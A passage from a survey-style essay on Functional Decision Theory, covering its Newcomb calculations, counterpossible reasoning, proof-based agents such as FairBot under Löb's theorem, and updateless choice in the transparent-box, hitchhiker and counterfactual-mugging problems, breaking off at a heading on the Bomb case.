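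Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the common form to claim support from a theorem of Joyce's. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will maximize expected utility, but it leaves open how she should suppose that she performs an act. They think FDT merely fills this gap in a new way. Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies. In a blackmail case, if FDT recommended refusing to pay, the agent would probably not receive a threat at all, so she would have nothing to refuse. She would then be evaluating refusal by imagining a situation in which she refuses no one, which he thinks conflicts with the theorem's assumptions. This difficulty does not arise in the standard Newcomb problem, because the agent faces the boxes whatever the predictor expects.

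### FDT's calculation in Newcomb's problem

Suppose that Fiona, who follows FDT, faces a predictor who is 99% accurate. Using the FDT map described above, she calculates as follows:

1. She sets the output of her decision function to one-boxing.
2. She follows the arrows. Her act becomes one-boxing, and the probability that the box is full becomes 99%.
3. She works out the expected payoff: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0, or $990,000.
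4. She goes back to her original model and sets the output to two-boxing. Her act becomes two-boxing, and the probability that the box is full becomes 1%.
5. She works out the second payoff: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.
6. Since $990,000 is more than $11,000, her decision function returns one-boxing, and she takes only the opaque box.

Anyone who knows that Fiona follows FDT can do the same calculation, so the predictor has no trouble foreseeing her choice.

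Fiona can foresee it too. She is now almost certain that she will one-box, and therefore about 99% sure that the box is full. Under FDT she still should not take the other $1,000, because to evaluate two-boxing she has to repeat the fourth step, which replaces her confidence that she will one-box with the supposition that her function returns two-boxing. The probability of a full box falls to 1% again, so two-boxing is still worth $11,000. CDT would instead hold the 99% fixed and value two-boxing at 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $991,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing.

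Unlike a follower of CDT in Death in Damascus, she does not change her mind once she is sure of her choice. Her belief about what she will choose does not affect the two values she compares, because she overwrites that belief when she calculates each one.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the scenarios Fiona compares "hypotheticals" and liken them to notes on scratch paper. She uses them to choose, and they do not describe what she thinks is true. A two-boxer can accept that the procedure is consistent and still ask why Fiona should rely on a scenario in which the box is probably empty when she is 99% sure that the real one is full. The calculation does not answer that question, because it assumes that she should suppose a different output and let the prediction change with it.

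In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky answers that any deterministic agent who compares options must imagine impossible outcomes, since her procedure has only one possible output. A follower of TDT imagines outputs she does not yet know to be impossible, because she does not know her decision as a logical fact while she admits that further thought might change it. Yudkowsky argues that a follower of CDT, by contrast, imagines that she and a perfect simulation of her give different answers, which she could know to be impossible. Schwarz objects to a similar charge made in the FDT paper. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function returns one-boxing, and he keeps the contents of the box fixed. With a fallible predictor, this is a case in which the prediction was wrong. Yudkowsky's charge is therefore strongest when the predictor runs an exact copy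 of the agent.

### Why the self-reference is harmless

FDT's formula looks circular because Fiona has to calculate FDT's output using a model that contains a variable for that same output. The variable's name also includes a reference to the model.

The first worry is that Fiona would need to know her answer to find it. She doesn't, because she can use a variable for a quantity without knowing its value. The observer of the two calculators can write "the product of 678 and 987" in her diagram and reason about both screens before multiplying the numbers. Similarly, Fiona tries out each possible value of her variable and compares the results. She would get stuck if she tried to discover the value by simulating herself in full, since the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on, but the formula doesn't require this.

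The second worry is that a model which describes itself would have to be infinitely large. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it with Stephen Kleene's 1938 theorem, which shows how to construct programs that use accurate descriptions of themselves. A simple example is a "quine", a program that prints its own source code. It can contain a template of itself with a gap, and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template. The program is finite, and its complete description appears only when it runs. Fiona's model can refer to itself in the same way.

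These answers show only that the formula makes sense. Fiona also needs the right arrows in her map, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for finding them. They consider this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

### What to suppose different

When Fiona supposes that FDT returns two-boxing, she supposes something impossible if that mathematical function in fact returns one-boxing. Schwarz wonders why she should not instead suppose only that she is the kind of agent who two-boxes in this problem. Such agents are possible, so she would not have to reason from a logical impossibility. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat it as fixed that she follows FDT.

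Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related variant, in which the agent asks how well she would do with other decision functions and then imitates the best one. They think it does not avoid the difficulty, because the predictor modelled the function she actually uses, and she would have to suppose that his model of that function had behaved like a different one. This objection is convincing if she holds the model fixed. But Newcomb's predictor studies whoever is going to play, so he would presumably have built a different model if she had been a different kind of agent. Supposing that she had a different disposition therefore seems enough to support one-boxing.

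Supposing only that an agent's own disposition is different does not support everything that defenders of FDT want. Suppose Fiona, who follows FDT, faces a prisoner's dilemma with a stranger from a distant planet who also follows it. If she supposes only that she herself is disposed to defect, the stranger still cooperates, so defecting looks better. If she supposes that FDT recommends defecting, the stranger defects too, and cooperating looks better. This broader supposition lets her cooperate with agents whose only connection to her is the way they reason.

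Schwarz's Procreation case shows a possible drawback of that breadth. In it, a man believes that his father also followed FDT in deciding whether to have children. Suppose the man values a happy life without children at $1,000,000, a miserable life with them at $900,000 and not existing at $0. Let q be the probability that he would not exist if FDT had recommended against having children. On the broader supposition, remaining childless is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 and having children is worth $900,000, so FDT recommends having children if q is more than 10%. If he supposes only that he is disposed to remain childless, his father's decision doesn't change, and remaining childless is worth the full $1,000,000.

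Several readers objected in the comments on Schwarz's post. One argued in 2019 that the case is impossible if father and son are certain to choose alike. Each generation would have had children only because of the generation before, and the first ancestor without such a reason would have had no children. Schwarz replied that he meant the link to be probable, not certain, and that he could not see even a statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better in this case.

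Another reader objected in 2022 that the comparison with CDT is unfair, because a follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, while a follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and none. This objection relies on FDT's way of comparing options, which Schwarz rejects. The second man already exists, and he would have the good life if he had no children, whichever theory he followed.

A third reader, also in 2022, pointed out that the father's existence did not depend on his own choice, whereas the son's seems to depend on his. The father would therefore have had no reason to accept a miserable life, so he cannot have faced the same choice, and the two decisions are not linked. Schwarz answered that he had said only that the son has reason to believe they faced the same choice. FDT works from the agent's beliefs, so given that belief it may still give the son the advice Schwarz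 describes. But if the belief is false, the case does not count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does best in fair problems, because they limit that claim to agents with accurate beliefs.

A defender could also appeal to the formula, in which Fiona varies FDT's output only for a particular set of beliefs, map and observation. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by X", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, in which every input is specified. Father and son have different memories and evidence, so strictly speaking they run different computations. On this reading, the son can suppose a different output for himself without changing his father's.

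Yudkowsky and Soares, however, rely on a looser reading elsewhere. In one example, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of FDT would all vote because they reason alike, though no two of them have quite the same beliefs. In another example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to someone and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, but skipping each visit is worth $1,000 to her. Under FDT she goes today because she expects to make the same decision next week, even though her memories will be slightly different then. If choices this similar count as linked, a defender needs a further reason to separate the father's choice from the son's.

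Another comment on Schwarz's post raises the same issue with three identical autopilots that receive the same data and control the plane by majority vote. Under CDT, every steering command from one autopilot has the same value if the other two are working, because they will outvote it. FDT avoids this problem because supposing a different output changes all three commands. But the commenter feared that the supposition would also change the commands at every similar moment in the past. The plane would then have been somewhere else, and the calculation would no longer fit the instrument readings.

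Schwarz took this worry seriously but wanted a simple worked example to confirm it. The strict reading of the formula answers the worry, because the three autopilots have the same data now but had different data a moment ago. But that reading doesn't link today's visit to the gym with next week's. FDT needs a map that links the ten voters to one another and the weekly visits to each other without changing the plane's past, and the formula takes this map as given.

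## Supposing that an algorithm answers differently

FDT's map is hard to specify because a function has exactly one output for each input. If FDT returns one-boxing for Fiona's beliefs, it cannot also return two-boxing for them, just as 6288 and 1048 cannot add up to 7337. Whenever Fiona evaluates an option that FDT does not recommend, she has to suppose something logically impossible, which philosophers call a counterpossible.

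Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator called "true" that would revise an agent's beliefs as if a given mathematical sentence were true. With it, one could ask how likely one famous conjecture would be if another were false. They did not know how to define this operator, so they asked instead for a map of what depends on an algorithm's output. Whoever draws the map still has to decide what depends on an impossible output.

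### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

In his referee's report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that we have no good models for supposing impossible things. The most familiar examples of such suppositions are in proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. None of those primes divides the result, so there would have to be a larger prime. Mathematicians accept such conclusions about what would be the case even when they contradict the supposition.

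If Fiona's suppositions worked this way, she could derive anything from them. She could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but also that it would contain $1,000,000 and a round square. She could not calculate an expected payoff from such contradictory conclusions.

She could try to accept the supposition without accepting everything that follows from it, but Schwarz doubts that her revised beliefs would then be a probability function. She must presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic. If arithmetic entails that her function returns one-boxing, the laws of probability require her to give that output a probability of 1, because whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. But she is supposing that the function returns two-boxing, so she should give that output a probability of 1 too, even though the function can't return both.

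This threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT, because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something. Fiona could follow FDT's formula without the theorem, but an expected payoff is an average weighted by probabilities, so she would need some other account of the weights.

Defenders of FDT have a partial answer in logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that an agent has not yet worked out. It keeps many of the useful properties of a probability function without requiring the agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. But it is designed for agents who are unsure of a mathematical fact, and Fiona may have to suppose that a fact she has already established is false.

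Schwarz also asks what else should change when we suppose that an algorithm's output is different. We understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, such as that it had rained in Paris yesterday, but a claim about what FDT returns is not about any particular place or time. Say that FDT actually recommends tea in a café and cooperation in some unrelated dilemma. When Fiona supposes that it recommends coffee, it is unclear whether she can still assume that it recommends cooperation. If she can't, she might order tea because of the advantages of cooperating elsewhere. The case of the three autopilots raised the same difficulty about past commands.

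### Open conjectures and deterministic agents

Yudkowsky and Soares discussed counterpossibles before Schwarz published his report, and called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT also needs only a small part of counterpossible reasoning, mainly about how a predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output. People can already, to some extent, notice that others are predicting them and take this into account.

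These mathematicians, like an agent who is still deliberating, do not yet know which supposition is impossible. Once Fiona has worked out that FDT recommends one-boxing, she does know, but she still has to evaluate two-boxing. A mathematician who had proved the twin prime conjecture would have no standard method for telling which other theorems would fail if it were false.

People reasoning about an open conjecture also treat its falsity as something they might learn, much as EDT treats an act. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for a version of FDT that conditions on logical facts in this way. But they had no definition of a probability conditional on a false logical sentence.

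They also argue that CDT faces a similar difficulty, since any deterministic agent has to imagine acts she will not perform. If it makes no sense to say that Fiona controls what her function returns, they think, it makes no sense to say that a deterministic follower of CDT controls her own act, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer either theory.

If the past and the laws of nature determine that Carl, who follows CDT, will take both boxes, we can still imagine him taking one without contradiction, by imagining a slightly different past or a small breach of the laws. Imagining a different output for a fully specified mathematical function does involve a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that CDT needs an account of what a deterministic agent "could" do, but there is one available to CDT that is not available to FDT.

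### Letting the agent search for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein had already encountered the problem of mapping what depends on an algorithm's output when they tried to formalize UDT. An agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in another machine, even if that machine's program was disguised or written in a different language. It would also need to know how to represent an opponent that copies its choice only 80% of the time.

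Their alternative does without a map. It treats the agent's surroundings as another program, E(), which calculates the payoff and contains the agent's program, A(), wherever someone runs or models it. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = a, then E() = u", where a is an act (or a policy) and u a payoff. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs because one can encode them as numbers. The agent proceeds as follows:

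1. It lists the possible payoffs from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best payoff, it checks for each act in turn whether PA proves that the act leads to that payoff.
3. It performs the first act for which there is a proof. If there is none, it moves on to the next payoff.
4. If it reaches the end of the list without finding a proof, it performs a default act.

Suppose that an agent of this kind faces Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor runs the agent's source code to make its prediction. E() then runs A() once to determine whether the opaque box is filled, runs it again to determine which boxes the agent takes, and adds up the money.

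The agent first looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000. To win that amount, it would have to two-box after the predictor's run had returned one-boxing. The two runs always give the same answer, so it finds no such proof. It then tries $1,000,000. If A() returns one-boxing, the predictor's run does too, so the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. This has a short proof from the code of E(), and the agent one-boxes. The proof itself connects the choice to the prediction, so nobody had to draw an arrow from one to the other.

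No real program could carry out this procedure in full, because there is no general method for finding out whether PA proves a given sentence. The agent would need an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build a practical program. A more important limitation is that the procedure needs a provable payoff. If the predictor sometimes errs at random, there may be no proof that one-boxing leads to any definite amount. Proofs may also be unavailable if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

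### How an agent can prefer $5 to $10

The sentences the agent tries to prove have another weakness, which is that "if X, then Y" is true in standard logic whenever X is false. So if PA proves that an agent will not perform some act, it also proves, for any payoff, that the act would lead to that payoff.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its program checks a list of sentences about what each choice pays. Suppose the list begins with this sentence, S: "If A() takes the $5, the payoff is $5, and if A() takes the $10, the payoff is $0." If PA proves S, the program takes the $5. Otherwise it continues down the list, which includes the correct sentence about the bills.

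One would expect the program to find no proof of S, since the $10 bill is obviously worth $10. But there is one, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. According to Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA also proves S. The argument is:

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. The program discovers this at its first check and takes the $5.
3. The payoff is $5, so the first half of S is true.
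4. The program does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if S is provable, it is true. PA can establish this from the program's code, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves S.

The agent takes the $5. Researchers call such a proof spurious, although everything it proves is true. The sentence about the $10 is true only because the agent relies on it and leaves the $10 behind, much as an EDT agent in the cosmic ray problem can confirm her odd belief about herself. A program that checked the correct sentence first would have taken the $10.

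Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids the mistake by starting with the best payoff. It looks for a proof that some act leads to $10 and finds the obvious one. They credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing why a spurious proof cannot mislead it. Suppose an act seemed to lead to the best payoff only because PA had proved that the agent would never perform it. The agent would then perform it, and PA would have proved something false, which can't happen if PA proves only truths. Another safeguard is a rule that the agent must immediately perform any act it proves it will not perform. If the axioms are sound, this rule also ensures that no such proofs exist.

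These safeguards protect an agent evaluating its own options, but not one evaluating another program's. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a setting where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore also proves that if it returned Med, it would get 3. The procedure may therefore identify Med as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose High. An agent using their procedure can choose well without having a correct general account of what would follow from other choices.

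An agent that used probabilities instead of proofs might handle random events better. But it would have to condition on outputs that its program does not give, and these may have a probability of zero. Soares and Fallenstein fear that this would bring back many of the difficulties they found in EDT.

### Two programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose that two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma, and that each program can read the other's source code. If both programs cooperate, each person gets $2, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the person who submitted it gets $3 and the other person gets nothing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither person could do better by submitting a different one.

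A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can form such a pair. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant comment in one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. Running the opponent's program to see what it does doesn't solve the problem, because if the opponent does the same, neither run ever finishes.

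Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, it seems that they could just as well both defect as both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does:

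1. If A is provable, B is true, because the second program cooperates when there is a proof of A. Similarly, if B is provable, A is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove A and B separately.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both programs therefore cooperate, and each person gets $2.

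If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The two programs can be written in different languages and can even use somewhat different axioms. They also don't need an oracle, as long as each can search through long enough proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* gives a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets $2 when it could have had $3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof can use the additional axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs the axiom to prove that FairBot defects against such a program, because FairBot does so only if PA does not prove that the program cooperates, and PA alone cannot rule out such a proof.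 PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against programs that always cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues compare this game with Newcomb's problem and see provability as a framework for reasoning about what would happen if an agent acted differently. But FairBot follows a fixed rule, without evaluating what would happen if it gave a different answer, and a small change to the rule can reverse the result. For example, a program might defect only if PA proves that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two such programs provably defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Someone therefore has to choose a good rule in advance, and Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining the best one.

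### Whether FDT is specific enough to assess

Researchers still use proof-based cooperation. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots form a program equilibrium. This result covers programs that can read each other's code, but it does not provide the general account of counterpossibles that FDT needs.

In 2022 a reader of Schwarz's blog compared thought experiments to the tests programmers run on their code. One would write a decision theory as a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, then score the strategy. The reader claimed that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replied that FDT is "still only a sketch", whereas CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations, and that someone also has to decide what counts as passing. Nobody can run the test on FDT in general until it has been written as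 a program.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, goes further, arguing that FDT gives almost no verdicts. A predictor's model of an agent is unlikely to be an exact copy of her algorithm. To apply FDT, she must therefore ask what the model would return if her own algorithm, a different mathematical function, returned something it cannot return. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this question has no answer, and that FDT therefore gives no verdict even on Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

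An obvious remedy is to ask what the agent would expect if she learned that her algorithm two-boxes. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Suppose a gene made people more likely to two-box and the predictor tested only for the gene. Learning that her algorithm one-boxes would still be evidence that the money is in the opaque box. FDT would then recommend one-boxing, although its defenders don't want its recommendations to depend on such evidence. It would also recommend not smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

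A defender of FDT could count only what the agent would learn about other algorithms, since a lesion is not an algorithm. But suppose an algorithm checks whether people have the lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Not smoking would then be evidence that the algorithm had found no lesion, so FDT would again advise against smoking. Defenders need a measure of how closely two algorithms are related that is not just the correlation between their outputs, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no plausible candidate.

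The claim that FDT gives almost no verdicts is too strong if one counts the proof-based procedure as a version of FDT. That procedure gives a definite answer whenever the agent can prove what each act leads to. The predictor can run a differently written program, as long as PA proves that it always gives the same answer as the agent. The objection is much stronger when the agent is human and the predictor is a psychologist who is right 99% of the time. In that case, FDT's calculation relies on a diagram that someone drew to fit the intended answer. CDT needs a diagram too, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for the other arrows FDT requires.

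A second version of the essay adds a case where FDT's verdicts are clear but look arbitrary. One predictor tests for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. Another runs a simulation that always yields the same prediction as the gene test. Yet FDT recommends two-boxing with the first predictor and one-boxing with the second. Bentham's Bulldog imagines both predictors sending a signal to the box, with the earlier signal determining its contents, and thinks it cannot matter which arrives first. A defender of FDT can answer that if the agent's function returned something else, the simulation's prediction would change but the gene test's would not. That answer is a counterpossible claim, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that such claims have a definite meaning.

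Some replies accept part of the criticism. One reader thought it unfair to call FDT empty, since it contains important ideas that need more work. The same reader thought the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation could settle whether two systems run the same algorithm. This would help with exact copies, but not with algorithms that are merely similar. Other defenders say FDT was deliberately vague, as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and that UDT is more concrete because it has a clear goal, the globally optimal policy. But to find that policy, the agent still has to know how a predictor would respond to each possible policy. Soares and Fallenstein met this difficulty when they tried to formalize UDT.

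*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating the logical decision theories as advice about commitment. This avoids the problem for predictions that have not yet been made. Committing is an ordinary act, so an agent can compare the results of committing and not committing without supposing anything impossible.

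## Choices made after the outcome is visible

FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing in the standard problem, but they disagree once the agent can see what the predictor has done. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the contents of the boxes, so EDT, like CDT, recommends whatever pays most given what she sees. FDT may still recommend leaving money behind, because its calculation does not take her observation as given. This is called updateless choice, which means that even after observing the outcome, the agent follows the policy that was best before she observed it.

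### Two transparent boxes

In Drescher's transparent-box problem, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees both full.

When an agent can see that the million is there, CDT values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. EDT gives the same figures because the agent already knows what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor foresees that followers of either theory would take both boxes, so they nearly always find the second box empty and leave with $1,000.

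Under FDT, Fiona uses what she sees only to identify which output of her decision function to vary, the one for a full box or the one for an empty box. In her map, the prediction depends on what she would do on seeing a full box, and the prediction determines what she sees. If the predictor is 99% accurate and Fiona would two-box on seeing an empty box, her options have these values:

- One-boxing on a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010
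- Two-boxing on a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000

She therefore takes only the million. (Yudkowsky and Soares print a garbled figure for two-boxing, but their inputs give $11,000.) The assumption about the empty box hardly matters, because if she would also leave the $1,000 behind when the box is empty, the values would be $990,000 for one-boxing and $10,010 for two-boxing.

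At this point in their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares also print a formula that conditions on seeing a full box, but their calculation and their general formula for FDT leave that condition out. If Fiona did include it, two-boxing would be worth $1,000 more by her calculation too.

Fiona can see the money in the second box, but when she imagines two-boxing, she imagines that the box would probably have been empty. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by treating her present thoughts as the procedure she runs when she sees a full box. If that procedure ended in two-boxing, the predictor would probably have left the box empty, and then only the predictor's model of her would have run the procedure.

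In the standard problem, a one-boxer can say that she expects to leave richer than if she had taken both boxes. When the boxes are transparent, she knows that one-boxing will leave her $1,000 poorer. Some people would still one-box. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. Many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their reasons also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to put in the million.

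### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes giving up the money seem more natural. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should the agent pay once she is in the city?

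CDT says no, because she has nothing more to gain. EDT agrees, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer. A follower of either theory who foresees this in the desert cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her there. FDT recommends paying. The driver may be reading only the agent's face, but what her face reveals depends on what she expects to do in the city, and she has worked that out by running her own reasoning in advance. The expected losses are:

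- For someone who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990
- For someone who would not: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0, or $990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem equivalent to the one with transparent boxes. The payoffs support them, because each outcome with the boxes is worth exactly $1,001,000 more than its counterpart in the desert:

| Transparent boxes | Payoff | Hitchhiker | Payoff |
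|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a full box and one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 |
| Sees a full box and two-boxes | $1,001,000 | Reaches the city and keeps the money | $0 |
| Sees an empty box and two-boxes | $1,000 | Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 |

Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change which option has the higher expected utility. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons. The most vivid image is a death in the desert in one problem and money left in a box in the other. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

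The moral difference can change what CDT recommends, though. Someone who cares more about keeping her word to a rescuer than about $1,000 will pay even if she follows CDT, and the driver will see that her promise is sincere. A test of FDT therefore needs a hitchhiker who cares only about her own money and survival, and it is much less obvious that she should pay. Someone who is sure that two-boxing is right can also use the equivalence to conclude that a selfish hitchhiker has no reason to pay once she has arrived.

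### Counterfactual mugging

An agent who gives up $1,000 in these problems usually gets a million dollars or survives. In counterfactual mugging, which Dai used to illustrate UDT, she gets nothing in return for her money. The predictor asks her for $100 after one result of the coin toss, and would have paid her $10,000 only after the other.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more than a policy of refusing. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) rules out the ordinary reasons for paying afterwards. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so she could not have committed to paying beforehand. The predictor will never return, and her payment has no other effects. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel branches of the universe, which excludes paying so that another version of her can collect the reward in one of them.

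The coin also makes the cost of updateless choice much more common. Someone who would two-box on seeing a full box rarely sees one, but the predictor asks half of all people for $100, and those who would refuse keep it while those who would pay lose it.

FDT's formula recommends paying, as UDT does, because it does not condition on how the coin landed. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined, but notes that Yudkowsky favoured paying if the offer is repeated, since paying could make a reward more likely next time. CDT also seems to recommend paying when the offer is repeated, so it differs from UDT only when the offer is made once.

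A reader of Nesov's post proposed a more realistic version. Only two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and each costs $100. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would probably pay him, and one reader pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you have a lasting relationship with Bob and want to encourage such favours. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings from you if you were someone who would not have repaid him. As with the driver, CDT can take into account most of the features that make paying attractive.

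The case for paying is stronger if the game is symmetrical. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would always pay is certain to gain $9,900, and someone who would always refuse gets nothing. CDT still recommends refusing, because paying now does not affect what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way. EDT may recommend paying, because paying is evidence that she would have paid in that case too. But in this version she is no longer giving up money purely for the sake of something that did not happen.

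Another reader imagined a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Nesov's predictor. Let p be the agent's initial probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p her probability of meeting the original predictor. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call No-mega unfair, because he rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. But the case also raises the question of which beliefs an updateless agent should treat as her initial ones. Once she has met the original predictor, she knows that she has not met No-mega. If she may use that knowledge, one might ask why she may not also use her knowledge of how the coin landed, and refuse to pay. If she may not use it, her choice depends on how likely she initially thought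 she was to meet various strange beings. One reply is that she should keep her initial probabilities, because for every being who rewards refusal she can imagine another who rewards payment. This helps only if she considers the two about equally likely.

### Precommitment and the value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for one-boxing with transparent boxes. One is that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to one-box if they had advance notice, so it should also be rational to act as though one had. The toxin puzzle casts doubt on the premise behind this argument. Schwarz agrees that an agent should bind herself if she can do so before the prediction, but he thinks that binding turns her later self into an automaton that only carries out a plan and no longer decides based on its information and goals. If he is right, the automaton's success does not show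 how someone who still has a decision to make should choose.

However, *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* explains that a follower of EDT could precommit only if she fully understood the problem and had the opportunity to do so before she saw the contents of the boxes. If she first hears of the problem when the full box is already in front of her, she can no longer precommit. A follower of UDT or FDT needs no such opportunity, which is a practical point in favour of the argument.

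Another argument against EDT is that it violates a common assumption in economics, that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something because she could always ignore it. Suppose an agent who follows EDT can put on a blindfold before she sees the boxes, and the predictor takes this into account. With the blindfold on, she faces the standard problem and one-boxes, which EDT values at $990,000. If she looks, she will two-box whatever she sees, which is worth $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to see the boxes. An agent who follows FDT would pay nothing, since she would one-box even after seeing a full box.

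This argument does not count against CDT, because a CDT agent two-boxes with or without the blindfold and so has no reason to buy it. The assumption about information also has exceptions. The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof of it in 1967, but Schwarz discusses counterexamples. A witness to a robbery may be in danger because she has seen the robber's face. Even an FDT agent would decline to look if the predictor filled the second box only for people who chose not to look. EDT's case is troubling because the harm comes entirely from what the agent will do with the information.

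An evidential decision theorist can reply that the information will help her once she has it, because anyone who sees a full box gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. She wants to avoid looking only because of how she assesses the problem beforehand. The argument from information, like the one from precommitment, therefore assumes that her earlier assessment should govern her later choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the other two arguments get their force from a third, based on utility. Agents who follow FDT nearly always see a full box, while those who follow CDT or EDT nearly always see an empty one. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from her for fear that she would believe them.

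In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that what he would want for his daughter depends on what he knows. If the predictor were long dead and he knew what was in the boxes, he would hope that she followed CDT, because she would then take all the money available. If he didn't know, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. The appeal to a loving parent therefore supports FDT only if the parent knows no more about the contents than someone evaluating policies before the prediction. If the daughter could see that the box was full, a parent beside her would want her to take both boxes.

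### The Bomb case

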